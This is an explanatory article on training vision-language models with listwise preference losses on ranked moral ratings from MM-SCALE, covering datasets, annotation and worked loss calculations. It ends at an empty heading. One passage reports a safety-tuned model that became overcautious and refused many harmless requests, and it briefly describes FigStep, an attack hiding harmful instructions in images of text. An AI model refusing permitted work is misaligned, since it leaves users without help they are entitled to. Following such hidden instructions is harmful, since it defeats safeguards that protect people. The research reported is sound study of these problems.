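# Listwise preference optimisation for training vision-language models on ranked moral judgments

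## Moral ratings as a training signal for models that see images

Listwise preference optimisation trains a model to score several items in the order that people ranked them. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to moral judgments about pictures. One image in the dataset comes with three short descriptions of possible actions, all related to physical discomfort or helping. On a scale from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5 (very acceptable), people rated "being grateful" 5, "drinking something to cool off" 4 and "getting someone water" 3.

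Each description is a *scenario*, and the scenarios under one image, ordered by mean rating, form a *ranked set*. To train on this set, a researcher gives the model the image and the three scenarios, gets a score for each, and adjusts the model so that it scores gratitude highest, then the cool drink, then fetching water. If the method works, after thousands of such sets the model should rank unfamiliar actions under unfamiliar images roughly as people would. The model never receives a reason for the order. Many readers would put fetching water first, and a model that agreed with them would be marked wrong.

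### Vision-language models and fine-tuning

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text or, with a small added layer, a score. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual parts. A visual encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and a projection layer converts those features into the same form as the tokens, or small units of text, that a language model reads. The language model then processes the picture and the words together. Both the encoder and the language model are normally pretrained, and the language model's original training text already contains much about how people ought to behave. Training on moral ratings therefore adjusts what the model has already learned from that text.

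Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and the training program changes the model's parameters to reduce that loss. The program can change all the parameters or, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), only a small added set.

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of multimodal models into three phases. Pre-training links images to language, mostly with captions. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions in the expected form. The last phase, alignment with human preference, usually uses pairs of answers in which one is preferred. At the time of the survey, most multimodal models had not gone through this phase.

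Fine-tuning can also undo earlier training. Zong and colleagues gave the same 200 unsafe questions, without images, to a language model (Vicuna, 7 billion parameters) and to LLaVA-v1.5, a VLM built on it. The language model failed to refuse 9.5% of them and the VLM 26.5%. Retraining the VLM without the harmful examples they had found in its training data lowered its rate only to 22.5%. A VLM may therefore not keep the good behaviour of the language model inside it, which is one reason researchers began to build safety data with images.

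### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgments because most people can tell which of two answers is better, though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any piece of text a single score for quality. Finally, the first model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

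Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only the better of those shown. Both answers in a pair can be wrong, or both right, and the model can still learn from the difference. A comparison ranks the two items but doesn't place either on an absolute scale.

### From a yes or no to a grade

The coarsest label is a yes or no. Zong and colleagues' VLGuard dataset has 2,000 training images, of which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, labelled 977 harmful and 1,023 safe, with no human rater at this stage. GPT-4V then wrote one instruction and response for each harmful image and two such pairs for each safe image, one with a safe instruction and one with an unsafe instruction. This gives about 3,000 examples, and the VLM learns by imitating the written responses. The yes-or-no label therefore applies to the input and indicates whether the model should answer it or explain why not.

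Fine-tuning LLaVA-v1.5 on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples cut its failure rate from 90.4% to zero on FigStep, an attack that hides harmful instructions in images of text. Without the ordinary examples, the model became too cautious. It answered only 41.6% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, down from 91.2% before fine-tuning. With the ordinary examples, it answered 80.8%.

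Yes/no questions remain common in moral testing too. *MORALISE*, a 2026 benchmark of 2,481 real image-text pairs, has one task on whether something is morally wrong and another on which moral norm it violates.

A choice between two responses gives a finer training signal. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,788 items, each with a question, an image, a chosen response and a rejected one. The responses come from 12 VLMs. GPT-4V again chose between them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and it judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, so that position would not affect the choice. In samples of 530 pairs for each type of question, people agreed with GPT-4V on 94% to 98% of pairs.

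LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 44% of 265 harmful test questions before training on these pairs and to none afterwards, whether it was trained with DPO or with PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm). Lambert's warning about the word "preferred" also applies to this data, since an automatic safety classifier flagged 11.7% of the chosen responses in the training set as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

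What a model learns from a pair depends on which two items are in it. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on about 10,000 pairs per run and varied which models the responses came from. When the pairs came only from the three safest models, one simple text attack still succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 6.5% when they came from all 12. The researchers attribute the difference to a lack of contrast, since a model that sees only safe responses has no bad pattern to learn to avoid.

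MM-SCALE uses graded ratings that people give to several actions. The example of the cool drink shows why these are useful. Its three scenarios are rated 5, 4 and 3. Yes/no labels that counted everything at 2.5 or below as unacceptable, the cut-off Park and colleagues use for a binary-label baseline in their first version, would make all three "acceptable" and lose their order. Rating each scenario once orders all three pairs, while a single choice between two scenarios orders only one.

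The advantage grows with the length of the list. A set of *m* scenarios contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs and has *m*! possible orders, so three scenarios give 3 pairs and 6 orders, while five give 10 pairs and 120 orders. Five ratings can settle all ten pairs, provided no two scenarios tie. Ratings also record distance. Under another image, "Mark lets Catherine leave and makes his own dinner" received a 5 and "Mark forces Catherine to stay and make him dinner" a 2, a much wider gap than the one between gratitude and a cool drink. (A yes/no label would have caught this particular difference as well. What it misses is differences between actions on the same side of the line.)

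Elsewhere, developers often collect grades but discard them before training. Lambert describes how users of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated answers, pair the highest-rated answer with a randomly picked lower-rated one. In early work at Anthropic, researchers asked people to mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer over another, then reduced the result to a plain preference before training the reward model. Collecting graded judgments is therefore not new, but listwise training uses their whole order in the loss function.

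More detailed ratings are useful only if the added detail reflects moral judgment. A third image in MM-SCALE is paired with scenarios about safety in the dark. "Bringing a flashlight" got a 2, the same as "going outside when it's too dark", and "always looking where you're going" got a 3. It is hard to see why bringing a flashlight would be unacceptable. Park and colleagues read these ratings as a tension between precaution and personal autonomy. That may be right, but raters who were careless or unsure what the question meant could have produced the same numbers, and a model trained on the full order learns from those numbers too. The first version of the paper leaves open whether binary agreement is enough or scalar ratings give a model more information, even though it had just compared the two in training.

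The first version cites the VLGuard paper for its binary baseline and the SPA-VL paper for its pairwise baseline, but it trains every model on MM-SCALE's own ratings. Its results therefore compare ways of using one dataset and don't show how well VLGuard or SPA-VL works as training data.

### Ranking actions instead of answers

Preference training normally uses rankings of model outputs. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a research roadmap, describes preference data as teaching a model which outputs to prefer, and lists SPA-VL as an example. Lambert writes that developers want comparisons between answers from the model being trained, or from a closely related one, because each model family phrases its answers differently.

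The scenarios in MM-SCALE describe what a person might do in the situation an image shows, and are not answers to a user's question. A model that learns to score them is more like a reward model than a better-behaved chatbot. It might give a low score to forcing Catherine to stay but still write a message pressuring her to stay when a user asks for one, because the training objective does not cover such requests. A developer could in principle use the scores as a reward when training another model to talk or act. The first version of the paper does not try this. It compares its training methods by how well their scores and rankings match human ratings of scenarios.

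The word "alignment" also needs care. In the first version it means agreement with the annotators, who were crowd-workers in the United States and Great Britain. Their ratings record opinions, so a model that reproduces them perfectly has learned what these people find acceptable. The data can't settle whether they are right. The second version makes explicit that a model that departs from the benchmark is disagreeing with the annotators' consensus, which is different from being morally mistaken.

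### The two versions of MM-SCALE

The paper changed a great deal between February and November 2026, down to its subtitle.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 February 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Subtitle | *Grounded Multimodal Moral Reasoning via Scalar Judgment and Listwise Alignment* | *Evaluating Evidence-Grounded Moral Judgment in Vision-Language Models* |
| Scenarios | 32,212 | 21,977, under 8,444 images |
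| Experiments | Fine-tuning of four VLMs with listwise, pairwise and yes/no objectives | Tests of existing VLMs, with no training |

The first version presents MM-SCALE as training data. Park and colleagues fine-tuned four open VLMs in three ways each, and report that the listwise objective gave the best rankings on all four. With each rating, annotators also gave a modality label recording whether the judgment rested on the text, the image or both, but the listwise training did not use these labels.

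In the second version, MM-SCALE is a benchmark, and the abstract restricts the images to evaluation. The benchmark tests whether models give ratings close to the human ones, rank scenarios under one image in the same order as people, and base their stated reasons on the evidence that people relied on. The second version also casts doubt on NDCG@5, a ranking measure that the first version used as main evidence for its gains. NDCG@5 stays high across the models tested, although they order only 53% to 62% of scenario pairs as people did, and guessing would give 50%. These pairs exclude close cases, because their mean human ratings differ by at least one point.

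A checklist at the end of the second version states that the work involved no model training. This version leaves out the earlier experiments without giving a reason, so the February text remains the only source for MM-SCALE's training results.

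## How ranked sets of scenarios are built from human ratings

To build MM-SCALE, Park and colleagues took everyday situations from an existing text collection of moral judgments, kept those that an image could show, generated the images and paired each with several scenarios. Three annotators rated each scenario, and the mean of their ratings determined its rank. A model trained on these rankings is therefore influenced by the choice of situations, images and scenarios, as well as by the ratings and how they were combined.

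### Everyday situations from Commonsense NormBank

The situations come from Commonsense NormBank, a text-only dataset of 1.7 million moral judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues compiled it to train Delphi, a language model that predicts people's moral judgments (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). About 1.5 million of the judgments come from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday situations, and the rest come from three smaller datasets. Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn all of them into questions and answers. The answers are verdicts in words, such as "it is okay" or "it is bad", rather than grades on a scale.

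NormBank includes both moral rules and social conventions because its compilers saw no clear line between them. This may be partly why MM-SCALE's annotators had to judge the moral acceptability of bringing a flashlight. Critics have objected that some NormBank entries aren't moral judgments, and that a short text gives too little context to judge an action. An image can supply some of that context, which is much of the appeal of building on NormBank this way.

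Most of NormBank's annotators were educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. MM-SCALE replaces their judgments with new ratings but keeps the situations, so the choice of which situations to include still comes from NormBank.

### From a situation to an image

Many of these situations are hard to draw. In the second version, Park and colleagues describe giving each NormBank setting to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, with a prompt that asks whether an image could depict it. The model picks one of three labels:

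- *Abstract* covers feelings and unspoken social matters. The prompt's example is feeling proud of an accomplishment.
- *Mixed* means that an image can show the action or the place, but the moral reading depends heavily on the text.
- *Concrete* means that an image can show everything that matters, as with a small child left alone near a swimming pool.

GPT-5.2 also returns a confidence score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason.

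The check applies to the setting, not to each scenario placed under the image, so scenarios about feelings still get into the dataset. The set about physical discomfort includes "being grateful", and another set includes "feel guilty when you have stolen something". A picture of a shop can't show either very well, so annotators have to judge them almost entirely from the words.

Two image generators then produced the pictures. For the second version, Park and colleagues started with 10,186 candidate images and kept 8,444 (83%) after cleaning. Of those, 4,331 came from Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open model, and 4,113 from OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

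### What the annotators did

The annotators were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They first had to pass a short task showing that they understood the rating scale and the modality question. Pay was set at $12 an hour, based on how long the work took in pilot studies. According to the paper's second version, workers needed an approval rate above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks, but the first version gives different thresholds.

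A worker saw one image with three to five scenarios. The task's title described the rating as the moral acceptability of the scenarios "given the image as setting". For each scenario, the worker chose a rating from 1 to 5 and then a modality label for what had most influenced the judgment.

Some people give higher scores than others, a common problem in rating data, and showing the scenarios together helps keep this from affecting the ranking. If the same three people rate a whole set, a generous rater raises every scenario's score without changing the order. But if different people rate different scenarios under one image, a strict rater may lower the score of only one, which can change the order. This could happen to scenarios added to a set later, and MM-SCALE has many opportunities for such additions.

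### The MORALE interface

Park and colleagues collected the ratings with an interface called MORALE (a different thing from the MORALISE benchmark). It puts a VLM into the annotation process. The VLM is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay the same throughout and it learns nothing from the annotators. The process runs as follows:

1. A warning tells the annotator that some content may be distressing, and the annotator can leave.
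2. The annotator sees an image and a scenario, and gives a rating and a modality label.
3. The frozen VLM rates the same scenario.
4. If the two ratings differ by one point or more, the interface asks the annotator to reconfirm. The annotator can keep the rating or change it.
5. If the ratings are closer than that, the interface invites the annotator to write a new scenario, some other action that could take place in the same image.

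If a worker's rating disagrees with the model, it gets a second look, which catches slips such as reading the scale backwards. If the two agree, the worker is invited to write something new for the same image, which adds variety and shifts effort away from cases the model already handles.

In the second version, reconfirmation happened for 5,284 of 21,977 scenarios (24.0%). Annotators changed their rating in 366 of those cases (6.9% of reconfirmations and 1.7% of all scenarios). Disagreement with the model therefore rarely led annotators to change a rating, so its direct effect on the ratings must be small. Park and colleagues add that leaving out all reconfirmed scenarios changes NDCG@5 by less than 0.01, but this offers limited reassurance because NDCG@5 also differs little between models.

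The 24.0% is oddly low. If the frozen VLM gave whole-number ratings, a gap of less than one point would mean an exact match, so the model would have matched the annotators on 76% of scenarios. Since the largest possible gap is 4 points, its average error would be at most 0.96 points. The six VLMs tested in the second version missed the mean human rating by 1.16 to 1.63 points on average. Perhaps the frozen model gave fractional ratings, or the comparison did not run on every scenario. Otherwise, it predicted these annotators' ratings much better than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.7 did.

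The larger worry is that the scenarios annotators wrote depend on the choice of VLM. Annotators were invited to write a scenario when the frozen model agreed with them. A different VLM would have agreed with them on different images, so they would have written scenarios for those images instead, and perhaps of different kinds. Park and colleagues say they did not try another model and cannot rule this out. The check also prompts a second look only when the annotator and the VLM disagree, so it misses mistakes they share.

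### From ratings to an order

Park and colleagues illustrate the interface with a set of three scenarios about theft. They give no ratings for it, so the numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Scenario | Ratings (invented) | Mean | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning up to and returning what was stolen | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 1 |
| Feel guilty when you have stolen something | 4, 5, 3 | 4.00 | 2 |
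| Letting someone back in who has stolen from you before | 3, 4, 2 | 3.00 | 3 |

Ordering the three scenarios by mean human rating gives three pairs. Owning up ranks above guilt by 0.67 points and above letting the thief back in by 1.67, while guilt ranks above letting the thief back in by 1.00. A training method that uses only the order treats the 0.67-point difference as just as certain as the 1.67-point one. The second version's evaluation leaves out close pairs, so it would drop the comparison between owning up and guilt.

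The mean of three whole-number ratings can take only 13 values, from 1.00 to 5.00 in steps of a third, so ties are common. A single rating can create one. If the third annotator had rated owning up 2 instead of 4, its mean would have fallen to 4.00, the same as guilt's.

The order of this set records which scenarios people find more acceptable. The scenarios aren't options for one person to choose between. The thief owns up or feels guilty, and could easily do both, while the shopkeeper decides whether to let the thief back in. Nobody in the shop could use the ranking to decide what to do, and training on it doesn't give a model practice at weighing alternatives.

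### How long the lists are

The first version has 32,212 scenarios on 9,260 images, an average of 3.48 per image. The second has 21,977 scenarios on 8,444 images, an average of 2.60. The number of images fell by 9% and the number of scenarios by 32%. At the first version's average, the 816 missing images would account for only about 2,800 of the 10,235 missing scenarios, so most of the loss must have come from removing scenarios from the sets that remained.

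Workers saw at least three scenarios per image, but the second version averages only 2.60, so at least a fifth of its images must have one or two. If every image kept at least two, at least 40% have exactly two. A ranked set of two is just a pair, so it gives a listwise method no ordering beyond that pair to learn from. The training experiments used the first version's data, where the sets were longer. Repeating them on the second version's data would give the listwise method less to learn from.

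The first version also dropped scenarios whose ratings had high variance, meaning that the annotators had disagreed widely, while the second kept them. Dropping these scenarios gives a model cleaner targets, but it removes the cases on which people are morally divided and makes the annotators look more united than they were. The second version is smaller even though it kept these scenarios, so some other kind of cleaning must explain why it shrank.

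### How far the annotators agreed

Plain percentage agreement can mislead. If nearly every scenario deserved a 5, annotators who always answered 5 without reading would agree almost perfectly. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a measure that corrects for this:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed among ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if ratings were assigned at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. For grades, 1 and 5 can count as further apart than 4 and 5. For unordered labels such as text, image and both, any two different answers count as equally far apart.

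In the second version, alpha is 0.74 for the acceptability ratings and 0.71 for the modality labels. The average squared difference between two ratings of the same scenario was therefore 26% of the difference expected by chance, which is the average for two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. For modality labels, disagreement was 29% of the chance level. By a common convention, alpha values above 0.8 count as reliable, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Both values fall in the lower range, which is respectable for moral questions.

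The alpha of 0.74 is limited evidence of agreement within ranked sets, for two reasons. First, Park and colleagues calculated it on what they call the multiply-annotated subset. The phrase suggests that some scenarios had only one rating, which is hard to reconcile with three annotators for each. Second, alpha pools scenarios from all images. People will agree that returning stolen goods is better than forcing someone to stay and cook dinner, and such easy contrasts raise alpha even when the two scenarios belong to different images. A listwise loss uses only contrasts within one image, where the scenarios are often closer together, so agreement there could be a good deal lower than 0.74.

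### What the modality labels record

In the second version, agreement on the modality label was 82% for scenarios that rested on the text and 61% for those that rested on the image. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to visual cues being more ambiguous than words, not to careless annotation. That is plausible, but the percentages alone don't rule out carelessness.

A modality label is also an annotator's report of their own thinking. An annotator may sincerely believe that the image determined their rating, even though they would have given the same rating without it. Testing this would require hiding the image from some annotators and comparing their ratings with those of annotators who saw it.

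*MORALISE*, which first appeared in May 2025, already labelled whether a moral violation was conveyed mainly through the text or the image. Those labels describe the test item, whereas MM-SCALE raters report what their own judgments were based on, so two people can give the same rating based on different evidence.

### Checking the generated images

Generated images can have mangled hands, strange lighting or objects that make no sense. For the second version, Park and colleagues manually inspected a sample and found minor distortions in 9% of images, lighting or texture problems in 4%, and severe artifacts in 2%. They removed the images with severe artifacts or flagged them so that analyses of visual evidence could exclude them.

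They also repeated part of the evaluation on 1,000 real photographs with matching captions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated images. NDCG@5 and the rate of low-acceptability scenarios each changed by at most 0.01. The steady NDCG@5 is not very reassuring, for the reason given above. Kendall's tau on the real images was about 0.69, which, without ties, would mean that the two rankings compared put roughly 85% of pairs in the same order. That is far more than the models achieved for pairs under one image, so this tau probably describes a different comparison, perhaps across images.

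The two generators mattered more than the artifacts. The mix of modality labels differed between them by at most 4.7 percentage points, but the mix of ratings differed by as much as 15.7 points, mostly at the low end of the scale, with noticeably more disapproved actions for one generator's images. A model trained to predict ratings one at a time could learn to give lower scores to any image in that generator's style. This would not help it order the scenarios within a ranked set, because they all share the same image. Learning from rankings under one image has this advantage whether the model is trained on pairs or whole lists.

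### How often the image changed the judgment

The first version's main evidence that images add something a text-only dataset would lack is a comparison with NormBank. For 68.1% of scenarios, the judgment made with the image differed from the original label, which was based on the text alone.

The comparison is loose because much more than the image changed between the two judgments, which different people made at different times for different projects. NormBank's verdicts are phrases, which someone has to convert to numbers before comparing them with ratings from 1 to 5. If "it's okay" is converted to the neutral rating, a 4 for the same action counts as a shift, even though the annotator may agree with the original verdict. Two groups of people would also disagree on some scenarios even if neither saw an image.

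If the images caused the shifts, shifts should be much more frequent where annotators reported relying on the image than where they relied on the text. In the second version, Park and colleagues found that the rates of upward shifts, downward shifts and no shift were broadly similar in all three modality groups, including scenarios judged on their text alone. A large part of the 68.1% therefore probably reflects the change of raters and scale. In this version, they treat the shifts as purely descriptive and no longer use them as evidence that the images matter.

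A better test would randomly assign annotators to rate the same scenarios on the same scale, with or without the image. Apart from chance, any difference between the two groups' ratings would be due to the image.

### Datasets that judge one case at a time

Earlier datasets in this area usually attach one action to each image. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced NormLens, which has about 2,200 such cases and 10,000 human judgments. Its central idea is that context can make a normally acceptable action wrong. For example, reading a book is normally fine, but it becomes wrong if the image shows the reader driving a car.

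To find such cases, Han and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of an image and asked for an action that would be acceptable there and a different context in which the same action would be wrong. After filtering out failures with further prompts, they searched 1.4 million image descriptions for one that resembled the new context and used the matching image. Whereas NormLens changes the context to make an ordinary action wrong, MM-SCALE keeps the context fixed and varies the action, which makes it possible to rank the scenarios.

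Five people judged each NormLens case as wrong, okay or physically impossible, and explained why. Other workers then reviewed the explanations, and judgments with implausible explanations were discarded. This is a stronger check on careless raters than MORALE's, which compares a rater's number with a model's, because the reviewers assess whether the rater's reason makes sense.

The results also show why human ratings are needed. The annotators saw only cases that ChatGPT had produced and filtered as examples of wrong behaviour. Of the 934 cases on which the annotators were unanimous, they rated 397 impossible, 350 okay and only 187 wrong.

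Han and colleagues preserved disagreement in their dataset. One part contains cases with a unanimous verdict, and another contains 1,049 cases on which people split between two verdicts. In the split cases, a model is correct if it matches either verdict. They left about 230 cases out of the evaluation because all three verdicts occurred. MM-SCALE instead takes the mean of the ratings, which hides disagreement. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 both average 3.00 and take the same place in the order, although people disagree only in the second set.

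The MM-MoralBench benchmark expands the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of short everyday scenarios that psychologists use to study different kinds of moral concern. Each scenario is paired with a matching picture generated by Stable Diffusion 3.0. The benchmark covers six moral foundations, a classification of moral concerns that MM-SCALE lacks. But a picture made to match a scenario tends to repeat what the text describes, and the cases are not grouped into sets.

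Neither design yields a ranked set. Ranking NormLens cases by how many people judged the action wrong would compare reading at the wheel with an unrelated action in a different place. A model could predict much of that order by recognising which images look dangerous. If the set instead ranks several actions for the same image, the model has to distinguish between the actions.

MM-SCALE lacks a useful option that NormLens gave its annotators, which was to mark a scenario as physically impossible. In NormLens, annotators unanimously chose that answer for 397 of 934 cases (43%), even after an automatic filter meant to remove such cases. MM-SCALE workers who thought a scenario made no sense in the picture still had to rate it from 1 to 5, and their ratings went into the mean.

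## How pairwise and listwise losses learn from an order

People's ratings rank the scenarios for an image, and the loss is a single number that measures how badly the model's scores fit that ranking. A pairwise loss compares scenarios two at a time, while a listwise loss uses the whole set at once. Both come from the same statistical model of choice and have the same formula for a set of two, so they can differ only on sets of three or more.

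In the formulas below, *s*(A) is the score the model gives scenario A, and a higher score means the scenario is more acceptable. "Log" is the natural logarithm, and exp(*z*) is *e* raised to the power *z*.

### Two scenarios: the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

*P*(A beats B) = exp(*s*(A)) / [exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B))] = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B))

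The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When *z* is the score gap *s*(A) − *s*(B), this value is the probability that A beats B, which is 50% for equal scores, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. The odds that A beats B are exp(*s*(A) − *s*(B)) to 1.

Suppose people ranked A above B. Training by maximum likelihood looks for the parameters that make the human choices most probable. In practice the program minimises minus the logarithm of that probability, which is the pairwise logistic loss:

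loss = −log σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)) = log(1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

The loss is 0.13 when A is ahead by 2, 0.69 when the scores are level and 2.13 when A is behind by 2. Its slope, or gradient, matters more than its value because it determines how hard training pushes on each score. Training pushes A's score up and B's down equally hard, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, which is 0.88 when A is behind by 2 and 0.12 when A is ahead by 2. The push shrinks as A's lead grows but never reaches zero.

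### DPO: a score made from two probabilities

Reward models in RLHF normally learn with this loss. They output the score it needs, whereas a language model gives only the probabilities of the answers it writes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to compute a score from those probabilities.

They start from the last step of RLHF. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for an answer, *r*(*x*, *y*) for its reward, π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π₀(*y* | *x*) for the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the same model before this step. RLHF tries to make the average of the following quantity as large as possible:

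*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and the positive number β controls its strength. This problem has an exact solution:

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

The best model takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high rewards. *Z*(*x*) is whatever makes the results add up to 1, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also run backwards, from probabilities to reward:

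*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), and the subtraction removes it. With *y*₁ as the preferred answer and *y*₂ as the rejected one, the DPO loss is:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)])

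This is the pairwise logistic loss again. An answer's score is now β times its *log-ratio*, which measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the scores become 0.069 and −0.069 and the loss falls to 0.63. (The loss can also fall while the preferred answer becomes *less* likely, provided the rejected one loses more.)

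Training gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the other's could make the language model degenerate.

Park and colleagues' models produce a score directly through a small added network, the score head, so they don't need the log-ratio. Training computes the scores and then applies one of three losses. For the BPO baseline, they specify only a "binary pairwise loss", which suggests the plain logistic loss with no reference model. If so, the first version of MM-SCALE compares ListMLE with ordinary pairwise ranking, and its results don't test DPO itself.

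### Three or more: choosing the best, again and again

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to a full ranking by imagining how someone might produce one. The person picks the best item from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains. At each step, according to a review, *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), the chance of picking an item is proportional to its strength, which here is exp(*s*). For the order A, B, C:

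*P*(A, B, C) = exp(*s*(A)) / [exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B)) + exp(*s*(C))] × exp(*s*(B)) / [exp(*s*(B)) + exp(*s*(C))]

A third factor for C would be exp(*s*(C)) / exp(*s*(C)), which is always 1. Ranking *n* items therefore takes *n* − 1 real choices.

ListMLE is minus the logarithm of this probability. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, introduced it for problems such as ordering search results. If *s*₁ is the score of the item that people ranked first, *s*₂ that of the second and so on down to *s*ₙ, then:

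loss = the sum, over *i* from 1 to *n*, of log[exp(*s*ᵢ) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)] − *s*ᵢ

For each position, the formula compares the score of the item that belongs there with the scores of all items from that position down. If the model gives all *n* items the same score, every order is equally likely and the loss is log *n*!, which is 1.79 for three items. A set of one item has a loss of zero whatever its score. The first version of MM-SCALE groups scenarios into sets of one to five, so its sets of one contribute nothing to training under this loss.

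With two items, the formula reduces to log[exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂)] − *s*₁ = log(1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))), which is the pairwise logistic loss.

The choice of loss is separate from the choice of score. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses this separation to sort existing methods into one family. Log-ratio scores give ordinary DPO when combined with the pairwise logistic loss, and listwise DPO when combined with ListMLE. Rafailov and colleagues had already derived listwise DPO in an appendix. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that *Z*(*x*) also cancels at every stage of the listwise product, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator of each fraction by the same amount. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, use listwise DPO to train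 vision-language models to rank video captions by accuracy. MM-SCALE uses a third combination, applying ListMLE to scores from a score head.

Xia and colleagues favour ListMLE for three reasons. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the length of the list. It is convex in the scores, so an optimiser that could adjust the scores freely would not get stuck in a false minimum. This guarantee does not extend to a neural network, which adjusts parameters that many scores share. Finally, under certain conditions and with unlimited data, minimising ListMLE leads to the order that people are most likely to give.

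### A worked example

Suppose people ranked three scenarios A, B, C, and the model currently scores them 1.0, 1.5 and −0.5. The model correctly places C last but puts B above A.

The three exponentials are 2.72, 4.48 and 0.61, which add up to 7.81. The model's chance of picking A first is 2.72 / 7.81, or 0.348. With A removed, its chance of picking B over C is 4.48 / 5.09, or 0.881. Multiplying these gives the order A, B, C a probability of 0.307, so the ListMLE loss is −log 0.307, or 1.18. The model's most probable order is B, A, C, with a probability of 0.469.

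For the pairwise loss, the gap between A and B is −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.97. The gap between A and C is 1.5, which gives 0.20, and the gap between B and C is 2.0, which gives 0.13. The total loss is 1.30.

| Loss | Value | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | 1.18 | −0.65 | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| Pairwise, all three pairs | 1.30 | −0.80 | +0.50 | +0.30 |

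Training moves each score against its gradient, so both losses raise A's score and lower B's and C's, and the largest gradient is on A's score. If a program could change the scores directly, subtracting half of each gradient would put A above B under either loss.

The pairwise gradients are larger overall, but a different learning rate would compensate for that. The more informative difference is in how each loss divides the downward push. ListMLE puts 70% of it on B, the scenario that is out of place, while the pairwise loss puts 63% there. The pairwise loss compares A with C separately from B, and the model gives C an 18% chance of beating A. In ListMLE's first step, C has to beat both A and B, and because B is a strong competitor, C's chance is only 8%. ListMLE therefore pushes C down less to keep it below A, which leaves a larger share of the push on B.

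The pairwise loss multiplies the pair probabilities as though each pair were a separate observation (a composite likelihood), while Plackett-Luce gives the probability of the whole ranking (a joint likelihood). *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) argues that splitting a ranking into pairs discards its structure and makes learning less efficient, though the difference between the two losses is easy to overstate.

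They have a point. In the example, the three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, but only six correspond to an order. The other two are cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The pairwise calculation gives these two impossible outcomes a combined probability of 12%. Excluding them and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 raises the probability of A, B, C from 0.272 to 0.309, almost the same as ListMLE's 0.307.

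The full set of pairs contains the same information as the order, since either can be worked out from the other. A pairwise method loses information only when it leaves out some of the pairs, for instance by using one pair per image, so a fair comparison has to give it every pair. The first version of MM-SCALE does not state how many pairs from each set its BPO baseline used. When the pairwise method uses every pair and each set has only three to five scenarios, the formulas give little reason to expect a large advantage for either loss.

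### Mistakes at the top and at the bottom

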